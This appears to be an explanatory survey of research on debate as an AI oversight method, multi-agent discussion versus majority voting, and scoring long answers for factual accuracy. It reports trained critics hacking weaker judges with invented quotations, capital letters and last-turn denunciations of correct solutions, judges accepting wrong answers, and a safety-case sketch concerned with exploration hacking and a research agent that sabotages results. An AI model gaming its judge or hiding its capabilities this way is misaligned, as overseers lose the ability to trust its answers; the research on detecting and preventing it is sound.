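In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. This is a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal learned in training.

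### A weaker judge and another round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve a problem by itself and had to rely more on the debate. The proposer exploited this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a reply produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

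This is some of the better evidence for debates of more than one round, which had shown little benefit with untrained debaters. But the normal judge gained nothing from the extra round. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critique alone had already kept the judge's verdicts reliable.

The arguments were often poor. When debates before the weakened judge ended with the critique, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it made accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge focused more on the mathematics in these longer debates, but the debaters had not learned to settle disagreements by breaking them into smaller claims, as the theory requires.

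### Limits on the critic

The results with a critic depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because long texts convinced the judge more easily. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the study that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They expect a critic to hack the judge unless the rules prevent it.

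In most runs, the critic's prompt told it to be honest by confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that affect the answer. Despite this, it conceded often early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving like a critic that the researchers had told to argue against every solution. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others concerned trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

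A word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. To see whether the model could be a better critic, Kenton and colleagues held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model can therefore judge solutions better than it can persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge is too reluctant to change its verdict or its votes are too erratic to learn from.

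### When the critic wins and the proposer still improves

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and got a more troubling result. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions. In the clearest case, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps.

The critic did this by attacking every solution in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still improved, and with the weaker judge it improved more than it did without a critic. This is probably because, as in the earlier example, a correct solution can be more likely to win than a wrong one even if both usually lose.

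| | Kenton and colleagues | The other experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model that debates | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Length of critiques | At most 50–150 words | At most 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
| Critic has the last word | Yes, except with the extra round | Yes |
| Judge during training with a critic | Stable for a long time | Rejects more and more correct solutions |
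| Proposer's accuracy | Rises and holds | Rises |

Critique length is the most plausible explanation for the difference, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over when they did not limit the length of its critiques. Speaking last cannot explain the difference by itself, since the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. In the other experiment, a stronger judge only slowed the decline.

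Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model had nearly mastered them, so the other team cut the model's reasoning short to leave room for improvement. Easy problems could also lead the critic to make false attacks, because when most solutions are correct, it can win more often only by getting correct ones rejected.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. Even if length is the main cause, the two experiments still disagree, because accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit but kept rising in the other experiment. Its runs lasted only about 100 steps, and the published curves come from a single random seed, so accuracy could still have collapsed later.

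### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied in 2026 how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. It used *best-of-N* selection, a cheap imitation of training in which a model writes many responses and a program keeps the one with the best score. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and in some tests 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored the results. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after reading critique *c*, an ideal critic would leave the proposer with

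$$\max_a \; \min_c \; J(a, c)$$

which means choosing the solution that survives its worst critique best. An ordinary critic, by contrast, leaves each solution with its average score. Suppose three critiques reduce one solution's score to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another's to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. An ordinary critic favours the solution with the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57. A critic that always finds its strongest argument favours the other solution, because its worst score is 0.5 and not 0.2.

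The main test used 28 questions, made up of programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. With an ordinary critic added, choosing solutions this way raised accuracy instead. Choosing the most effective of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, and optimising them also added little.

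Despite the average result, a stronger critic did help on half of the ten programming problems, because it was more likely to find an input for which the program gave the wrong result. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores across several critiques. Searching for the most damaging critique helped only on programming problems with rebuttals.

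In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, by contrast, training with a frozen critic worked no better than training with no critic. This may be because a long training run gives the proposer time to learn what a frozen critic overlooks, while choosing the best of 20 solutions optimizes only mildly against the critic.

Training can also teach tricks that work on every question, which selection within one question cannot. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at mathematics carried over to new problems less well than skill at convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. Arcadia Alignment itself considers the value of an optimised critic unsettled, because its method cannot detect small effects and its proposers may not have faced enough pressure.

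### What makes a judge easy to exploit

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) proposes that how soon a judge fails depends more on the judge's own quality than on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, without a critic, in twelve combinations of policy and judge. The judge's approval rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. No combination gained more than four points in accuracy, although the larger policy gained about five when it was rewarded for matching the true answers.

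Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the model had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was right except the total, which it gave as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted the solution.

Wang measured the damage by how many wrong answers the judge came to accept beyond those it had accepted from the start. If *f*₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts before training and *f* the share later, the *fooled fraction* is

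$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

The share of wrong answers that one judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up being fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69), and within each family of models the larger judge was fooled less than the smaller one. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the final fooled fraction also varied by family, at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

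The evidence on speed is weaker. A three-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead in ability over its policy than a seven-billion-parameter judge had over its own, yet it was 3.5 times faster to reach a fooled fraction of one half. This counts against the idea that the gap in ability determines how quickly judges are fooled, but Wang found that twelve combinations were too few to formally separate this explanation from one based on the judge's own quality. Almost all of the judges were at least as large as the policies, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model they assess. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, they both reduced its quality and widened the gap, so their result fits either explanation.

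How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. In Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, this takes the form of a simple identity. If *A* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-A)f - Am \;\le\; 1 - A$$

Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts and suppressed its reasoning, so that only about 20% of its answers were right. The share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, a gap of almost 74 points. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of these wrong answers.

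A change in the order of the judge's work removed most of the problem. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down an answer of its own before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, although it could see the proposed answer in both cases. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

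$$f \le 1 - s$$

where *s* is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly. Zhou's judge solved about 93%, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The much higher rate under the instruction to recompute shows that the proposed answer was influencing the judge's own calculation.

A related method, in which the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, also worked during training. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three training runs.

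The method depends on a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but hurt one with 1.7 billion, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The judge in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues solved two thirds of the problems, so even on problems of average difficulty, the bound would allow it to accept up to a third of wrong answers. The bound would probably allow more on the problems that the proposer gets wrong, since these tend to be harder. The method also needs a short answer that the judge can match exactly. It is useful where these conditions hold, but developers want debate mainly for questions that the judge cannot answer.

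### The claims of a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium of the whole debate game.
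2. At such an equilibrium, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the model is in use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after they have been developed. In safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to guide the search for hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch covers part of that life because the agent's training continues during use, but its four claims still concern one main danger, a dishonest agent.

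Kenton and colleagues have some evidence on whether training reaches an equilibrium. They matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training and found that both improved at first. After about 40% of the training, neither role showed consistent further gains, and the two did not keep returning to earlier strategies. This suggests that training had settled, though possibly on mediocre play. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce them. One check they propose is to continue training the critic against a frozen proposer. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking by the proposer. None of these experiments included that check.

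Continued training during use would keep the judge under pressure for as long as the agent works. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy stayed steady with a critic, which is encouraging, but they did not test a model in use or on tasks that change over time. The claim about outcomes depends on the agent's surroundings. Buhl and colleagues imagine a data centre that has no outside connection and that developers reset after each task, but debate experiments cannot show whether these precautions are enough.

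The experiments bear most directly on the share of wrong answers, which is far higher than the sketch requires. The best proposer trained by debate was wrong on about a quarter of the problems. Much of this is due to a lack of mathematical ability, since a proposer trained on the true answers was wrong on almost as many. But these errors still count, because the sketch treats an answer as honest only if it is correct. The sketch also requires a judge without large systematic errors. Current AI judges make such errors, as the critics' success with capital letters and invented quotations shows.

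The agent in the sketch would work on research questions that take a person one to three weeks, and nobody can grade all of its answers against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate training to tasks without clear right answers, and suggest grading the results with a stronger model that isn't used in the training. This stronger model could reveal a proposer that has learned to fool the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that fool both models. Zhou's experiment suggests there could be many such errors.

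## Discussion among several models without a judge

Many papers use "debate" for a procedure that has no judge and would be more clearly called *multi-agent discussion*. Several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. The procedure is meant only to get a better answer from the available models and, unlike judged debate, does not reward a model for exposing another's mistakes.

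### The original procedure

The best-known version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several copies of one model, called agents, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, and updates its own answer using them as advice.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
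4. The most common final answer wins.

Du and colleagues had three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT discuss their answers over two rounds. Accuracy rose from a single agent's 67% to 82% on arithmetic, from 77% to 85% on grade-school maths problems and from 64% to 71% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In short biographies of computer scientists, the share of correct facts rose from 66% to 74%. They did not compare discussion with a majority vote on MMLU or the biographies, and they also saw agents agree confidently on wrong answers.

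### The same number of answers, put to a vote

A single answer is too weak a baseline for a discussion, because a discussion also produces more answers. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers in total, so a fair control asks the same model nine separate times, with no exchange, and takes the majority answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of nine independent answers is right 73% of the time. A discussion that reached 70% would therefore be ten points better than one agent but three points worse than the vote.

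In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison on 23 openly available models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For biographies, it gives the share of claims that a reference article supported, out of those it supported or contradicted.

| Task | One agent | Three agents, three rounds | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
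| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Discussion beat a single agent wherever there was room to improve, but it never clearly beat the nine independent answers. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the agents reread each other's answers in every round. The biography result is harder to interpret. Nine biographies can't be put to a majority vote, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled them, which probably explains part of the nine-point lead.

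A vote can match or beat discussion even when it uses fewer answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the majority answer of five agents before any discussion with the majority answer afterwards. Across seven benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% after two rounds of discussion, 70.5% after five rounds and 76.9% with the vote before discussion. All of the vote's lead over two rounds of discussion came from the arithmetic benchmark, as the two methods scored about the same on the other six. With a small Llama model, the vote led by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

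Technical details can reverse such comparisons. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers from the agents' text by the method of the 2023 study, discussion scored 75.3% on grade-school maths and the vote scored 67.0%. The vote led by 94.0% to 88.7% once they made every agent state its answer in a fixed format. Ferreira and colleagues found an error that instead lowered discussion's scores. Some models wrote so much that the transcript left no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. Correcting this reduced discussion's average deficit in one comparison from 1.84 points to 0.06.

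The evidence is mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which discussion scored 1.3 points higher than voting at equal computing time, though the difference was within the margin of error. There are also no tests with the strongest current models. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, three GPT-4 agents did about as well with a vote as with discussion, but GPT-4 is now old.

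### Why an agent's average belief may not change

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of how agents update. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose three identical agents each start with 6 units on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After reading each other's answers, each holds 13 units.

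| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%. In general, if each of *N* agents has total weight *S* and belief *p* in the right answer, the expected belief after the round is

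$$\frac{Sp + Np}{S+N} = p$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single discussion may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts average out to zero over many discussions.

The theorem applies to one agent's belief, not to the group's vote. In the example, a vote on the three agents' first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion is right 64.6% of the time. The second vote is slightly worse because the same first answers have swayed all three agents. If the right answer had started at 40% instead of 60%, discussion would have improved the vote by the same small amount. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect discussion to help, but it does not strictly rule that out.

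The simplest version of the result requires identical agents that all see one another's answers. When the agents differ, their individual beliefs can change while their average stays the same. For example, if one agent believes the right answer at 80% and another at 40%, each with ten units of weight, one round moves them on average to 76.7% and 43.3%, which leaves their average at 60%.

The most questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. If so, a sound proof influences them no more than a guess does, and discussion loses its main purpose. Whether real models behave this way has to be measured. Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, and Qwen's changed by about a point or less on four of the seven benchmarks. But it fell by four to five points on arithmetic and grade-school maths and by nine on formal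 logic, so the theoretical model only roughly describes how real models behave.

### What would let discussion help

Discussion raises the expected belief in the right answer if each right answer adds more weight than each wrong one. In the example, if every right answer added 1.5 units and every wrong one 0.5, the expected belief would rise from 60% to 65% in one round.

To see how much this could achieve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried rules that favoured the previous round's majority. These raised discussion's average accuracy to about 76%, which is still no better than the plain vote.

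Confidence could serve as the weight if agents were more confident when they were right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, use reinforcement learning to teach agents to state a well-calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. They prove that such weighting can move beliefs towards the truth. They also start the discussion with as many different answers as possible, which makes the right one more likely to be among them. Together, these changes beat both ordinary discussion and majority voting on six benchmarks. However, choosing different answers hides how often the model gave each one, which a vote relies on.

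Agents could also learn to recognise the better argument. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add an agent's own critique of the answers to the updating model. The expected belief then becomes

$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

where δ measures how much more the critique favours the right answer than the agent's current belief does, and *C* is the weight that the agent adds in the round. Because *S* grows every round, later rounds help less. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the vote. If any two of *N* answers have correlation ρ, the vote is worth only about

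$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. This fits the finding by Ferreira and colleagues that mixed teams improved from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and gained nothing from later ones.

Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with known answers. The models solved each problem, then solved it again after reading two of their earlier solutions. After this training, five agents running a Qwen model with eight billion parameters averaged 56.7% accuracy when they voted on their first answers, and 61.6% after one round of discussion. With ordinary training, discussion lowered average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%. The new training evidently taught the model to use other solutions, but the discussion involved ten answers and the vote only five. A larger vote by the same trained model, with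 32 answers per question on three of the four tests, reached 65.0%. These results don't show whether discussion or voting is better when each uses ten answers.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues showing that discussion can improve on the first vote. The two do not conflict, because the theorem requires, among other things, that some agent has already given an answer that points strongly to the truth.

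### Right answers abandoned under pressure

Discussion can also make agents less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Over two rounds, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. In groups of one Llama and two Mistral agents, the vote on exam questions was right 40.0% of the time before discussion and 28.0% after. Telling the agents they would be rewarded only for right answers did not solve the problem.

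Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite, with helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. The studies used different models, and such counts also depend on how many answers are right at the start. If 80% of answers start out right and agents abandon a tenth of them, they must correct 40% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

Models' answers also depend on who the other agents appear to be. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority more often when the experimenters presented its members as part of the model's own group, and less often when they presented them as outsiders. This is a particular concern when copies of one model discuss a question, if they can identify each other as the same model.

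An agent can yield to the majority while its internal activity still represents the premise of its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found this in four models that had yielded to a unanimous majority. One small Qwen model yielded 8% of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 89% of the time when the experimenters hid it. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same agreement among agents that have not seen each other's answers.

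### Fact-checking with the same evidence

In the experiments above, agents mostly answered from memory. Pavlíček and colleagues instead gave every procedure the same written evidence on 300 real-world claims, mixed with passages about other claims, and did not allow searching. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

The tested procedure, called a Tribunal, gives models fixed roles instead of letting them discuss freely. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then decides what each quotation shows without seeing the proposer's interpretation. A fixed rule turns the accepted quotations into a verdict, or the Tribunal abstains.

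| Procedure, all with one nine-billion-parameter model | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading of the evidence | 186 |
| Vote of five readings, with the passages reordered | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| One reading, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict if it reached one | 195 |

The vote and the combined procedure used similar numbers of tokens, roughly 19,000 and 21,000 per claim. Their gains are small, given that the vote, which only reorders the passages, changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of the claims. The Tribunal did badly alone because it abstained on 132 claims. When it decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a single reading that decided.

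Separate roles did not prevent shared mistakes. In one test, the researchers withheld the real evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One remaining passage, about an unrelated story, mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, and the auditor, another copy of the same model, agreed. The program did not reject the quotation because it was genuine. A larger auditor from the same model family did reject it.

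### When different models help

Mixing models helps a group correct itself. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. But across 80 mixed teams of three, discussion scored an average of one percentage point lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Most of the benefit of mixing models therefore seems available from a vote alone.

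The members' ability matters more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%, and mixed teams fell in between. Wynn and colleagues found that discussion lowered the score of a team of two Llama agents and a weaker Mistral agent from 51.8% to 43.6% on exam questions, but raised that of a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents from 88.4% to 92.8% on grade-school maths. Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute for using different models. Three nearly identical personalities lowered the small models' score on common-sense questions by 7.3 points. More varied personalities did less harm but still brought no gain over agents without personalities.

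For a vote among models to help, the models need to make different mistakes, but models from different companies often make the same ones. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters with Google's Gemma model of 31 billion. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of these they gave the same wrong verdict. The larger and smaller Qwen models differed more, mainly because the larger one often declined to decide. Combining these two produced the largest improvement from a Tribunal. With the larger model as proposer and the smaller as auditor, the Tribunal raised the larger model's score from 156 correct verdicts to 186, the same score the smaller model got by reading the evidence once.

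## How a long answer is scored for factual accuracy

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims, so a single verdict can't describe its accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead checks each claim separately and reports the share that a trusted source supports, which is called factual precision. The ChatGPT biographies it tested contained about 35 claims on average, and 40% of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduced an automated version. Two later scores, SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024), build on this method.

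### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes this biography of Mary I of England: "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn. She became queen in 1553 and married Philip of Spain a year later. Her story is moving."

A language model first splits the text into five claims: Mary was Henry's daughter, she was Anne's daughter, she became queen in 1553, she married Philip in 1554, and her story is moving. The last is an opinion that evidence can't settle, so a careful scorer drops it. The program then retrieves evidence for each remaining claim, and a model labels the claim as supported or not. Mary's mother was Catherine of Aragon, so the second claim fails and the other three pass. The precision is 3/4, or 0.75. If the opinion had been kept and labeled unsupported, the precision would have been 3/5, or 0.60.

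| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Each sentence on its own | The same, then a rewrite of vague references such as "she" | Each sentence together with its neighbours |
| Drop | Nothing in the automatic version | Claims that a model considers irrelevant | Anything that is not a checkable event or state |
| Retrieve | Passages from Wikipedia | Google Search results | Up to ten Google Search results |
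| Add up | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

FActScore can leave "she" in a claim because it checks every claim against the article about the same person. SAFE rewrites each claim because it searches the web, and a search for "she became queen in 1553" needs the name. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) avoids this rewriting step by giving the model up to three earlier sentences and one later one while it splits the text into claims.

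Raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The test favoured VeriScore because raters had to pick the list with the least uncheckable content and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check. When the researchers tried that check on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. Both results come from VeriScore's developers, whose score competes with SAFE.

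### Precision, recall and length

Let *T* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports, also called the answer's *detail level*. Precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

SAFE and VeriScore add a form of recall, which compares *S* with a target number of supported claims, *K*:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

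$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

With *K* = 20, an answer that makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.45 and an F1@K of about 0.56. A shorter answer to the same question that makes three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.15 and an F1@K of about 0.26. The shorter answer would score higher on precision alone, although the longer one gives the reader three times as many supported facts.

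Rewarding a model only for supported claims encourages it to write less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model only when its answer contained no unsupported sentence. The share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Coverage of the points that a good answer should include also fell, from 0.459 to 0.334.

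F1@K has the opposite weakness. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding one more claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the longer answer above, this threshold is 28%, so a model could improve its score by adding guesses that are wrong more often than right.

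The choice of *K* can also reverse a ranking. With *K* = 3, the shorter answer would score 1.0 and the longer one 0.86. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models in a comparison, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. Song and colleagues used values from 11 to 32, depending on the kind of question. In their test, the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions averaged 43.5 out of 100 and the older one 56.0. They attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers.

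FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, whereas F1@K gives them zero, the same as an entirely false answer. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model's average VeriScore fell from 60.6 to 37.9 when it used a method that made it abstain if it was likely to be wrong.

A count of supported claims doesn't show whether an answer leaves out important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of another biography of Mary I that makes only supported claims but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed number *K* with a list of facts relevant to the question and measures how many of them the answer covers.

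### Consistency as a stand-in for truth

Some methods avoid retrieval by asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a sign of error. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would fail this test. A common measure, *semantic entropy*, groups answers that have the same meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Three different birthdays give an entropy of about 1.1, and three identical ones give zero.

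An error that the model makes every time has a semantic entropy of zero, as does a fact it knows well. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They measured how often a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, a test on which guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because the model sometimes varies its correct answers but never varies these errors.

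Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so this method misses a growing share of errors as models get larger. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) likewise concludes that existing detection techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

Comparing a model's answers with another model's can help catch self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model. This raised the detector's score from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions. The gain depends on the task and on which models a developer combines. For example, the large Qwen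 and Gemma fact-checkers that Pavlíček and colleagues compared shared most of their mistakes.

### Bad splits and missing evidence

Retrieval-based scores fail for other reasons, starting with how the answer is split into claims. Splitting can cause one statement to be counted several times. SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. If a biography includes the statement that winning a karate championship secured Chuck Norris's reputation, a search may confirm the win and the reputation without showing that one led to the other.

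Rewriting a claim to restore its context can pack several facts into it, so that one mistake makes the whole claim fail. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found unnecessary packing in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting method and 9.6% with a simpler method. The list of claims taken from an answer can also change from one run to the next. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues scored the same answers twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

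If a search finds no evidence about a claim, the claim gets the same score whether it is true or false. In a test of 320 claims, Song and colleagues' annotators found that the search results contradicted only 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42%. The researchers investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims further. A full web page confirmed one, two were too vague to check, and more searching produced only weak evidence against one of the other twelve. Wikipedia has gaps too. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three labelling errors, typically because the information was not in the article about that person. In another case, the article contradicted itself.

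*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) measured how much poor retrieval reduces accuracy. Language models were 14–22 percentage points more accurate when given evidence chosen by annotators instead of the retrieved documents. On a set of climate claims, a model was less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

In medicine, the same pipeline can miss most errors. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested it on long answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. With the best of four retrieval methods, GPT-5.4 labelled only 25.6% of these errors as refuted. Counting every verdict other than "supported" as a warning raised the figure to 55.8%, but then more than half of the warnings were false alarms. Searching the web instead of a medical collection caught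 fewer errors, and more reasoning did not increase the number caught.

Medical evidence often doesn't match the form of the claim being checked. An answer may give an adult dose of 400 mg while the retrieved passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. In one study, only 14.5% of the passages from the best retrieval method were good on all five criteria, which included whether a passage concerned the right group of patients and whether it affirmed or contradicted the claim.

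### True claims that do not help the reader

Precision gives every claim the same weight. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer to the question of whether calling an ambulance is free in Japan. The answer wrongly said that there is normally a fee, then gave the correct emergency number. If such an answer contained eight more true claims, its precision would be 0.9 even though it got the question wrong.

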